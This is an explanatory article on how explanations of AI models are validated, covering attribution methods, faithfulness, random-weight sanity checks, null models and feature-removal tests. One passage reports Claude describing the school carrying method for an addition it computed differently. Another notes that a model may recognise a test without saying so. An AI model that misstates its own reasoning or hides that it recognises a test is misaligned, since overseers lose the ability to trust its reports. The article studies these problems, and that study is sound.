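# Validating explanations of AI models: the checks and the institutions they require

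## What it means to validate an explanation

An explanation of an AI model is a statement, score or diagram meant to show why the model gave a particular output, or how it works more generally. Explanations are needed because many models cannot be understood by inspecting them directly. A large neural network contains millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts until the network's outputs fit the data, and reading those numbers does not show why it flagged a scan or gave a loan application a low score. Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that develops explanation methods, the procedures that produce explanations. Doctors, lenders, engineers and regulators use these explanations, and in some settings the law requires them.

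Most explanation methods only approximate the model, and the approximation can be wrong without any visible sign. Validating an explanation means testing whether it is correct and whether it is good enough for its intended use. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a clinician who reads an explanation to check whether a model's diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. If the explanation misdescribes the model, the clinician relies on the diagnosis for the wrong reasons.

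*In Terms of Explainability* (2026) defines an explanation as provably correct information that measurably helps a member of a target group understand something, in a given context and for a given goal. This definition is a good list of what a tester has to settle beforehand, but it is too strict for most purposes because it excludes every explanation that nobody has yet proved correct, which are the ones that need testing.

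### The main kinds of explanation

A feature attribution scores each input feature by its importance to an output. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a model that predicts flu for a patient. The attribution lists sneezing and headache as contributing to the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. When the input is text, the features are words and the attribution usually appears as highlighting.

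Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin built a method called LIME to produce such lists. LIME makes many altered copies of one input by switching some of its features off, records the model's output for each copy, and fits a simple model to the results, with copies closer to the original counting for more. The simple model's weights are the explanation, which holds only for inputs close to the original. The explanation also depends on which features the user chose to switch. As Ribeiro and colleagues point out, if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of important image patches can explain that label.

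SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, borrows from game theory a rule for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. It starts from the output to expect when no feature is known, adds the features one at a time, and credits each with the change that follows. Because the change depends on which features came earlier, SHAP averages over all possible orders. The share of feature $i$, its Shapley value, is

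$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

where $F$ is the set of all features, $S$ is any group of features that leaves out $i$, and $f(S)$ is the expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

Take a credit model with two features, income and debt. Its output is 0.2 with neither known, 0.5 with income only, 0.3 with debt only and 0.8 with both. There are two possible orders:

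| Order | Credit to income | Credit to debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income first, then debt | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 |
| Debt first, then income | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Income receives 0.4 and debt 0.2, which add up to the 0.6 between the starting value and the final output. Shapley values always add up to this difference. Lundberg and Lee proved that they are the only additive attributions that match the output exactly, give nothing to absent features, and never lower a feature's score when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. The proof covers how the 0.6 is divided, but not the 0.5 and 0.3 used to calculate that division. Most models cannot run with debt left blank, so the software has to fill the gap, typically by averaging over other applicants, and a common shortcut treats the features as independent. Where high earners also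 tend to carry large debts, that shortcut feeds the model combinations of income and debt that hardly ever occur. Two competent analysts who fill the gap differently can get different attributions from the same model.

A counterfactual explanation names a change to the input that would have changed the output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a bank that refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 but would have granted it at £45,000. The paper proposes such explanations to help the person affected understand a decision, contest it, and get a better one next time, without having to explain the model's internal logic. Anyone who can query the model can check a counterfactual by entering the altered application. But several may be true at once (a smaller loan might also have been approved), so someone has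 to choose which one to give the applicant. Each also describes only the model's behaviour, so it can be true even if a higher salary doesn't make the borrower more likely to repay.

Language models can also state their own reasons, either when a user asks or as a chain of thought, the step-by-step text a model writes before its answer. The last kind of explanation is an account of the model's internal parts and what they do. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". Anthropic found internal activity that stood for Texas between the question and the answer. When the researchers replaced it with the corresponding activity for California, the output changed to "Sacramento", which is good evidence that the intermediate step matters. Anthropic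 also reported that the method, at the time, captured only a fraction of the model's computation, that some of what it showed might have been an artefact of the tools, and that a prompt of a few dozen words took hours of human work.

### Faithful, plausible and correct

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes between the faithfulness and the plausibility of an explanation, a distinction most later work relies on. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model computes, and plausibility is how convincing it is to a human reader. An explanation can have either one without the other.

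Anthropic's researchers found a case in which Claude's explanation was plausible but unfaithful. When a user asks Claude how it added 36 and 59, it describes the method taught in school, adding the units and carrying the 1. Inside the model, the researchers found that one path estimates the sum roughly while a parallel path works out the last digit, and the two combine to give 95. The stated method is clear, familiar and mathematically sound, but the model didn't use it, and nothing in the conversation would alert the reader. This does no harm with a sum, but Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that case.

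They also conclude that human opinion cannot measure faithfulness, since people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Nor does better performance by users show that an explanation is faithful. They imagine software that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though every highlight would misdescribe the model. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, therefore treats helpfulness as a separate quality, called utility.

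Perfect faithfulness is probably impossible. An explanation short enough to read leaves things out, so it is always possible to find inputs on which it fails, and Jacovi and Goldberg thought it unproductive to keep collecting such failures. They wanted researchers to assess how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for similar inputs. A graded assessment is more useful to someone deciding whether to rely on an explanation, but it requires an agreed scale, and researchers have since turned the definition of faithfulness into many competing measurements.

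Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that even a faithful explanation can fail its users. They want explanations to be correct, meaning that they agree with a formally stated right answer to a stated question. Suppose a hiring model puts weight on the applicant's sex, and a feature attribution faithfully reports this. A regulator wants to know whether sex unduly affects the decisions, which the weight alone can't settle. The model may be using sex to predict job performance, or it may be using sex to remove a sex-related distortion from another feature, so that the final score no longer depends on sex. The attribution is enough for a developer who only wants to delete unused features, but not for the regulator, or for a physician who wants to know whether a feature in a clinical model has any biological relevance.

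To meet this demand, someone must write the question in mathematical form. Haufe and colleagues concede that no formal check can confirm that the mathematics matches what the regulator meant, so they propose that people from several professions agree on it. Answering the question may also require knowing how the data came about, which the model alone cannot show.

### The model, the explanation and the data

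A strange explanation can have several causes. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad image classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, regardless of the animal's appearance. LIME's explanation for one misclassified husky highlighted the snow. The data were faulty and the model had learned the fault, which the explanation correctly showed. Of 27 graduate students with some training in machine learning, 10 trusted the classifier before seeing the explanations and 3 trusted it afterwards. If the explanation had highlighted the husky's face instead, the classifier would have been just as bad, but more students would probably have trusted it.

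So a tester needs to judge the model, the explanation and the data separately. Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, argue similarly, and would also test how the explanation is presented to its reader. They compare this to software engineering, where programmers test each component alone, then in combination, and finally with users. They argue that presenting a correct explanation badly wastes effort, and that an incorrect explanation is dangerous when it is communicated well.

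Sokol and Vogt hold that if a model is simple enough to read, such as a short decision tree, its explanations are faithful by construction and only their presentation needs testing. Jacovi and Goldberg had already warned against this exemption. Researchers once regarded attention weights, which govern how much a language model draws on each word, as interpretable by nature, until experiments cast doubt on this. It is more cautious to treat "interpretable by design" as a claim that needs checking like any other, and the check takes little effort.

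### From explanations to accountability

People also expect explanations to deliver things that cannot be properties of an explanation, such as fairness and accountability. *Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* (2026) sorts these expectations by what they apply to. Faithfulness is a property of the explanation method. Fairness and safety are properties of the AI system, and improving them means changing its design or training. For example, a faithful explanation may expose bias in a lending model, but it does not remove that bias. Accountability and legal compliance are institutional outcomes, which depend on procedures and on people with the authority to act.

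The paper also argues that the institutional outcomes depend on the technical properties. If a bank's complaints staff work from false explanations, they will investigate the wrong thing, however good the bank's procedures are. The exact map of dependencies is a matter of judgement, and the paper says that others could draw it differently and that it still lacks large-scale empirical testing. But the general order is hard to dispute. Passing a test of faithfulness is a step towards accountability, but far from enough to achieve it.

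### Testing without the right answer

A model's predictions are easier to check than explanations of them. A bank can set aside old loans, run the model on them, and compare the predictions with what the borrowers did. An explanation usually can't be checked this way, because real datasets record who repaid but not the true reason for the model's output.

Human labels can serve as reference answers for explanations. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes HateExplain, a benchmark in which annotators highlighted the parts of a text that justified their own decisions, so that researchers could score a model's explanations by how well they match. The survey rightly lists this score under plausibility, because it measures how closely an explanation resembles a person's reasons, not the model's. It adds that free-text explanations lack even this kind of reference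 answer.

Every test therefore needs a substitute for the right explanation. A tester can change the input and see whether the output changes as the explanation implies, or use data or a model built so that the right explanation is known. Ribeiro and colleagues trained simple classifiers that could use at most ten features for any input, and knew which features mattered. LIME recovered more than 90% of them. But classifiers that simple can be understood without LIME, and the result carries over to complex models only by analogy.

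*Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes the same problem in current language models. Developers most need tools for examining a model's internals when they have no other way to answer a question, such as whether the model recognises a test without mentioning it. The paper recommends trying the tools on similar questions with known answers, while accepting that doing well on these has no value in itself. Failure on these easier questions is a bad sign for the harder ones, but success gives only some extra confidence.

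Any substitute check should meet the two conditions in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026): it must be able to refute the explanation, and it must use evidence that the explanation cannot influence. Asking a language model whether its explanation was honest fails the second condition, because the same model produces both the explanation and the answer.

### Who can run the tests

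The provider, which builds or supplies a model and usually its explanations, has the best access because its developers can inspect the internals, retrain the model and look up the training data. They also have the most to gain from a good result. Explanation methods often disagree, and Haufe and colleagues note that a provider can exploit this by choosing whichever explanation best justifies a decision, just as the inventor of a method can choose the measure on which it scores best. Some firms, including banks, employ internal validators who did not build the model. This removes part of the conflict of interest, but the validators still work for the same employer as the developers.

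Outside auditors are more independent, but they see only what the provider or the law allows, which may be the whole model or just its answers to their queries. Standards bodies write the procedures that other testers follow. So far these procedures have lacked detail. Haufe and colleagues describe guidelines from the World Health Organization and the International Telecommunication Union, and a preliminary German standard on explainability, as too abstract to show how to use an explanation method in a given case. Supervisors, the public authorities that oversee a sector such as banking, can demand documents and order changes. Courts get involved after someone disputes a decision, and mostly depend on experts to examine the model.

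The people affected have the least evidence for checking an explanation, often a single decision and the explanation itself. They cannot rerun the model with one fact changed. In the example from Wachter and colleagues, the refused applicant could test the bank's explanation only by raising their income to £45,000 and applying again, and by then the bank may have replaced the model.

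## Testing explanation methods on networks with random weights

Every neural network starts with random weights, the numbers that training later adjusts. Before training, the network has learned nothing, so testers know in advance that an explanation method has no learned reasons to find. If a method gives much the same explanation for the random network as for the trained one, the explanation probably has little to do with what the model learned. The random network is a null model, a system that lacks the mechanism in question, so testers can use it to measure how often a method reports something that isn't there.

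### Randomising the weights and the labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, ran this test on saliency maps, which are feature attributions for images that highlight the pixels a method scores as important. They randomised the weights of Inception v3, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs, in 17 steps from the output back to the input. After each step they recomputed the map for the same photograph and compared it with the trained network's map. In a separate run they randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact.

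Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it got more than 95% of them right, which it could do only by memorising them. On new images it did no better than guessing. If a map looks the same for this network as for one trained on the true labels, the map does not depend on how images relate to labels. They give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If the explanation stayed the same, a doctor could not learn from it how a scan relates to the correct diagnosis.

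They compared maps using the rank correlation between pixel scores, calculated once with the plus and minus signs and once without, and two measures of visual similarity. One of these, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares small patches of the two maps.

Two methods passed, the plain gradient and GradCAM. The plain gradient scores a pixel by how much the output changes when the pixel changes slightly, and GradCAM draws a coarser map from a late layer of the network. Guided backpropagation computes the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network. It failed because its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies a GradCAM map by a guided backpropagation map, also failed.

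Results were mixed for integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, and for a simpler method that multiplies the gradient by the input. A bird was still visible in their maps after many layers had been randomized, and the unsigned correlation stayed high. But the signed correlation fell to zero almost at once, so the maps no longer showed which pixels counted for the prediction and which against it. Both methods multiply by the input, so the shape of the image appears in the map whatever the weights are. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) confirmed this effect in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, and also found that conclusions about images do not carry over directly to text.

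The maps that changed least looked like the output of an edge detector, an image filter that uses no model. Adebayo and colleagues explained why this happens in a network with a single random filter. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the neighbouring units are switched on. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform area and changes at an edge, so edges show up without any learning. A person would also expect the important pixels to lie along a bird's outline, so looking at the maps does not reveal the fault.

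### The dispute over the test

A method can fail this test even though it depends on the model. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit. The map for a random network that just passes the image along will highlight the digit, and the map for a trained network should highlight it too, so similar maps may both be correct.

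They therefore built tasks on which the right maps had to differ. In one, the network had to tell whether a digit had lost its bottom half. In another, the image contained a digit and sometimes an added shape. One network learned to name the digit, and another learned to identify the shape. A third task used pairs of photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon, in which only one photograph determined the label. On all three tasks, guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks, and when the image held two objects, the method highlighted the one relevant to the task. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a useful method must depend on the model, but suspect that this condition is too weak to separate good methods from bad.

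Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from a conflict between two tests. Guided backpropagation did worse than plain gradients under randomisation, but better when they blurred the highest-scoring parts of an image and measured how far the prediction fell. They traced the conflict partly to noise. SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

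where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the scores in matching patches of the two maps, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance, and $C_2$ is a small constant. Two unrelated patches of noise have a covariance of zero, which makes the factor tiny. The test then counts the maps as very different, which is a good score. A method that printed random dots would do extremely well, and the gradients of deep networks do in fact resemble noise.

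The other cause is the randomisation procedure. It starts from the output, so the layers near the input stay intact for most of the test. If those layers do not respond to a patch of grass, no later layer can, so a faithful map leaves the grass blank before and after the later layers are randomised. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of such a network, its outputs stayed strongly correlated with the originals. A faithful map should barely change in that case, so a method could improve its score only by becoming less faithful. They conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects a method's maps at all, but cannot rank the methods that pass.

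Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. One version averages the maps over 50 slightly noisy copies of each image before comparing them. The other randomises the whole network and measures whether the map becomes more disordered, so it needs no similarity measure. With the disorder measure, guided backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient, reversing the 2018 order. Neither repair is fully convincing, because maps made of random numbers did not always rank last, and Hedström and colleagues' own reliability check gave the original test and both repairs scores between 0.52 and 0.74, where 1 is perfect.

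All the methods tested changed at least somewhat under randomisation, so they passed the yes-or-no version of the check. The 2018 conclusion about guided backpropagation therefore holds only for particular tasks and measures. The check that survived the dispute is modest, and it works best when researchers keep the signs, randomise the whole network, and choose a task on which trained and random networks should get different explanations.

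### Dead salmon

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025, since revised) extends the concern to nearly every kind of explanation. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose signals predicted the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had not corrected for the number of tests. A scan covers thousands of places, and testing each at the usual 5% level produces about 50 false positives per thousand.

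The paper repeats the exercise with BERT, a language model, after setting all its weights at random. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for patterns in its internal activity that correlated with whether a review was positive. They found some correlations that were statistically significant at the 5% level. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from a network's internal activity, and it did better than guessing. This is possible because a random network still turns each word into its own fixed pattern of numbers, and a probe can learn which patterns are associated with positive reviews.

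The paper acknowledges that the correlations are an easy case, because they would probably not survive a correction for the number of tests. Results that look large compared with guessing but not compared with a random network are more serious. The researchers trained probes on 1,000 film-review sentences, using ordinary BERT and 100 copies with random weights. Every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none differed significantly from the random copies. When the probes had to name each word's part of speech, only the middle layers differed significantly from the random copies.

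A third experiment shows that the comparison can also support a claim. It used probes to read the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160m, a small language model. The model's word vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38%. The trained layers preserved slightly more, and by the last layers they were clearly above the random baseline. The random copies kept the trained word vectors, so the comparison measured only what the later layers added. Comparing against a fully random network would have tested something different, so the paper recommends that researchers report which null model they chose.

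### A null test with invented numbers

Suppose a probe reads from a model's internal activity whether a customer's message is a complaint. Half the messages are complaints, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.50. The probe scores 0.72 on the trained network. The tester then builds 20 networks with the same architecture and random weights, trains a new probe on each, and gets an average of 0.66. None of the 20 reaches 0.72. (All these numbers are invented.)

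Against guessing, the effect looks like 0.22. But 0.16 of that is available without any learning by the network, so the effect of training is 0.72 − 0.66 = 0.06. To see whether chance could explain it, the tester uses the formula in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*:

$$p = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}$$

where $B$ is the number of random networks and $k$ is how many of them score at least as well as the trained one. Here $k = 0$ and $B = 20$, so $p = 1/21$, or about 0.048. If a single random network had reached 0.72, $p$ would have been 2/21, or about 0.095, and the result would have missed the usual 5% threshold.

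The p-value depends only on rank. It would still be 1/21 if the best random network had scored 0.719, so the tester should always report the 0.06 with it. Twenty networks are also too few for a search through many layers. A tester who probes 12 layers and applies the simplest correction needs a p-value of at most 0.05/12 for any one layer, which takes at least 239 random networks.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

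A sparse autoencoder is a tool for breaking a network's internal activity into parts that people can name. It learns a large set of components, called latents, and rewrites the activity at each word as a combination of a few of them. A language model then describes what each latent responds to, and researchers score the description by how well a language model can use it to recognise the words that activate the latent. Researchers have treated high scores as evidence that the latents are meaningful.

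In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with its published untrained version and with copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. As a control, they gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared, so that nothing in the input was consistent. In the largest model, the automated interpretability scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models.

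This is probably because a latent can be easy to describe and still trivial. A latent that responds only to the word "Tuesday" would get an excellent score, and a network needs no training to produce it. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different words. In trained networks the spread grew in later layers, as one would expect if the latents became more abstract, but in random networks it did not. The usual score did not reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues do not claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing real in trained models. They tested only one family of models, and they suggest that the autoencoders may be describing random networks correctly, since even a random network preserves some of the structure of its input. If so, the descriptions are correct but are not evidence of learned computation.

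### Several explanations that fit equally well

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sorts such problems into four failure modes:

| Failure mode | What goes wrong | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result varies with the sample, the random seed or the settings, or nobody corrected for the number of tests | Ordinary statistical practice |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network poorly | Reporting the error that remains |
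| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | Permitting fewer explanations, or running more informative experiments |
| Mismatch between measure and claim | The researcher measures one thing and makes a claim about another | Null models, in many cases |

The random BERT result combines estimation error with a mismatch, because a probe can show that a property is readable from a network, but not that the network computes it. The paper describes non-identifiability as the most fundamental of the four problems and traces it to two sources. Underspecification, where too many candidate explanations fit the data, mainly affects probes, feature attributions and sparse autoencoders. Overdetermination, where the network contains several mechanisms that are each sufficient to produce the behaviour, mainly affects methods that intervene on a network's internals.

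The paper gives a small example of overdetermination. A network receives an input of 0 or 1, copies it to two internal units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. One researcher switches off B, finds that the output still matches the input, and concludes that A produces the output. Another switches off A and concludes that B does. Both explanations fit perfectly, and they are equally simple, so a preference for simpler explanations cannot decide between them. Further experiments can rule both out. If a researcher sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but the explanation that credits only B predicts 0. Doing the same with B rules out the explanation that credits only A, leaving the one that credits both units. In a large network, however, nobody knows beforehand which experiments will distinguish between the possible explanations.

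Causal abstraction is a more ambitious method with the same weakness. It defines when a simple causal model, such as a short algorithm, is a faithful simplification of a network. The researcher matches each step of the algorithm to some part of the network's activity, replaces that part with its value from a different input, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) automated the search for a good match, which can spread one step over many neurons.

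*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that if the match between algorithm and network may be arbitrarily complicated then, under mild conditions, any algorithm fits any network perfectly. Its experiments used algorithms for two standard tasks, judging whether pairs of items are equal and choosing which name completes a sentence. Once matched to a network, the algorithms correctly predicted the effect of nearly every swap, even when the network's weights were random. The matches also worked on new examples, so they had not merely memorised their training examples. Testing on random networks therefore exposed a problem that holding back some data, the usual defence against such overfitting, would have missed. The paper suggests restricting the match to linear functions where there is reason to think the network stores information linearly, and otherwise weighing the match's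 accuracy against its complexity.

### Explanations as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes to treat every explanation as a surrogate model, a simpler stand-in that should answer certain questions about the network correctly. The researcher chooses a distribution of questions $\mu$, a set of permitted explanations $\mathcal{E}$ and a measure of error $D$. The quality of an explanation $e$ is its average error,

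$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\bigl[D(q(\mathfrak{C}),\, S_e(q))\bigr]$$

where $q(\mathfrak{C})$ is the network's true answer to question $q$ and $S_e(q)$ is the answer that the explanation predicts. The task is identifiable if exactly one permitted explanation has the lowest error, apart from differences that the researcher has agreed to ignore. In the example with units A and B, three explanations tied when the only question was how the output depends on the input, and one remained after questions about setting each unit were added to $\mu$.

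The paper therefore proposes a reporting routine. Researchers should state what behaviour they are explaining and which explanations they considered, report the remaining error, and say whether the evidence singles out one explanation. If it doesn't, they should report all those that fit. They should also show how much the result varies across random seeds and datasets, compare it with null models, and say whether their claim is descriptive, predictive or causal. Researchers could still choose questions that favour a preferred explanation, but readers would be able to see that choice.

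The paper answers five rival views. To those who expect better methods to solve the problem, it replies that most fixes so far, such as limiting the capacity of probes, were in effect statistical remedies. That history is fair, but it doesn't show that the field needs a general framework. The reply to realists, who hold that a network implements one true algorithm, is stronger. They need evidence that singles out that algorithm, which is what identifiability means. Those who would choose the simplest explanation can't choose between A and B, which tie. Others would treat explanations purely as descriptive statistics of the model, and the paper accepts this for descriptive claims but not for claims that a component carries out a step. Engineers who judge an explanation by its usefulness still need a baseline, because a benchmark without one can give a good score to a spurious finding like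 the one in the dead salmon study. The paper exempts exploratory work and studies of what people understand.

### What a pass is worth, and who can run the test

Any method that is supposed to reveal what a model has learned must pass this test, provided the random network should get a different explanation on the chosen task. But passing is not enough to validate a method. Reversing the sign of every score in a gradient map leaves the rank correlations unchanged, so the reversed map passes whenever the original does, even though it presents evidence for a prediction as evidence against it. Developers can also design a method to pass. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) altered two existing methods so that they passed, and claimed only that the change possibly improved the maps.

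Anyone who has a model's architecture can build random copies and run an explanation method on them. This often takes little computing power, since methods that explain a finished model need no retraining, and a tester can randomise one block of layers instead of the whole network. Measuring the effect of training also requires the trained weights, or at least the trained model's score from someone who has them. Shuffling the labels is harder because it requires the training data and enough computing power to retrain the model.

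An academic or a customer can run the whole test on an openly published model. Outsiders who can only send queries to a closed commercial model cannot randomise its weights, so they must rely on the provider to run the test or give them more access. They can partly make up for this by testing the same method on a similar open model, but the disputes over digits and text show how much the result can depend on the task.

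An auditor with access could make null tests a condition of use. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) does this for a method of reading a model's neurons with a fixed set of prompts. Each combination of model and prompt set needs its own "licence", which requires nine checks. Two are null tests, though not with random weights, and if either fails, nobody should read the neurons. The other seven have no pass mark and determine the restrictions on how researchers may use the readings.

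## Removing the features an explanation calls important

To test whether the features an explanation ranks highest drive the model's output, testers usually remove those features and measure how much the output changes. If the explanation is faithful, removing the top features should change the output a great deal, and removing the bottom ones should hardly change it. Comparing a trained network with a random one cannot show whether the top features drive the output.

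*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviews 362 publications that propose automatic ways of evaluating explanations. It lists 75 publications for tests of this kind, more than for any other approach except test data with known answers.

### Deletion and insertion

In the deletion test, also called pixel flipping, the tester ranks the features by the importance the explanation gives them. They replace the top feature with a neutral value, such as a grey patch, and record the model's output. Then they replace the second feature as well, and continue until none of the original input is left. The score is the area under the curve of these outputs. A small area is good because it means the output fell early. The insertion test starts from a grey image and restores the features in the same order, so a large area is good.

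Suppose a classifier has learned to recognise wolves by the snow behind them, like the one that Ribeiro and colleagues trained, and gives a photograph a wolf score of 0.9. The photograph has four patches. One explanation ranks them snow, head, body, sky, and another ranks them head, body, snow, sky. With invented numbers, the scores might be:

| Patches replaced or restored | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
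|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, snow first | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| Deletion, head first | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.525 |
| Insertion, snow first | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.725 |
| Insertion, head first | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.50 |

The explanation that ranks snow first does better on both tests, although many readers would find the other one more convincing. The tester needed neither human opinion nor a known right answer. The method also applies to language models, where a tester can change the factors that a model gives as its reasons.

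The model learned from ordinary photographs, and a photograph with half its area greyed out resembles none of them. The model's output may therefore fall because the grey patches make the picture unfamiliar, even if the part they cover didn't matter.

### Retraining after removal

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how much accuracy a network loses because altered images are unlike those it was trained on. The researchers replaced a random 90% of the pixels in images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with the average colour. A network trained on ordinary photographs classified 76.68% of the unaltered test images correctly, but only 0.5% of the altered ones. A new network trained on altered photographs classified 63.53% of the altered test images correctly. Most of the useful information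 was therefore still there, and the original network lost most of its accuracy because the altered images were unfamiliar.

They therefore proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". For each explanation method, they ranked the pixels of every training and test image and replaced the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% with the average colour. They then trained a network from scratch on the altered training images and measured its accuracy on the altered test images. A larger drop in accuracy meant a better explanation method. The study covered 18 variants of explanation methods and three image collections. Including a reverse test that kept the top pixels and removed the rest, the study used 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each.

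Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking of the pixels or an edge detector. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps from several noisy copies of the image, did not help. Two variants of SmoothGrad, one that squares the maps before averaging them and one that takes their variance, did far better than random.

An experiment on artificial data shows why Hooker and colleagues trusted retraining. They used 16 features, of which 4 were informative, and tested the worst possible ranking, which put those four last. Accuracy fell quickly when features were removed without retraining, which made this ranking look good, but with retraining, accuracy stayed level until the 12 uninformative features were gone.

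But the retrained network is not the model the explanation described, and it may rely on features the original ignored. ROAR is therefore better for comparing explanation methods than for checking explanations of a particular model, which is what a bank or its supervisor usually needs to do.

### The shape of the gap

Retraining can also give a good explanation a bad score. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good explanation highlights the object, so the tester greys out the left side of some pictures and the right side of others. The retrained network never sees the object, but it can work out the answer from the position of the grey patch. Its accuracy stays high, which counts against the explanation.

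Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found this leak in real data. They trained a network on nothing but the masks, the black-and-white maps of which pixels the test would remove, from a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With the masks from one explanation method, it named the right class almost 80% of the time, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full pictures. They describe the leak with an identity from information theory:

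$$I(x';C) = I(C;x'\mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\mid x')$$

Here $I$ measures how much information one variable gives about another, $x'$ is the altered image, $C$ is its class and $M$ is the mask. The left side determines the accuracy a retrained network can reach. The tester wants to measure only the first term on the right, the information in the remaining pixels. The second term is the information the mask gives about the class, and the third offsets it. If a network can tell exactly which pixels are missing, as it can when they are replaced with a fixed colour, the third term is zero and all of the mask's information about the class counts toward the score.

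Rong and colleagues therefore made the gaps hard to see. They filled each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, giving 1/6 to each direct neighbour and 1/12 to each diagonal one, and added a little noise. A tester can remove the most important pixels first or the least important first, and the two orders should broadly agree on which explanation methods are good. Replacing a fixed colour with the blended filling raised the correlation between the two rankings of eight methods from −0.01 to 0.61.

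Rankings with and without retraining now also agreed closely, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders, so Rong and colleagues dropped the retraining and called the resulting test ROAD, for "remove and debias". Evaluating one explanation method took 33 seconds with ROAD, compared with 65 minutes with ROAR, and the test again applies to the original model.

Both ROAR and ROAD still favour explanations that mark compact regions over those that mark scattered pixels. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half the pixels of bird photographs in two ways, neither of which depended on a model. A retrained network was still 71% accurate when the removed pixels were scattered, but 28% accurate when they formed a single random rectangle of the same total area. A network can infer a scattered pixel from its surroundings, but a rectangle may hide the bird's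 whole head.

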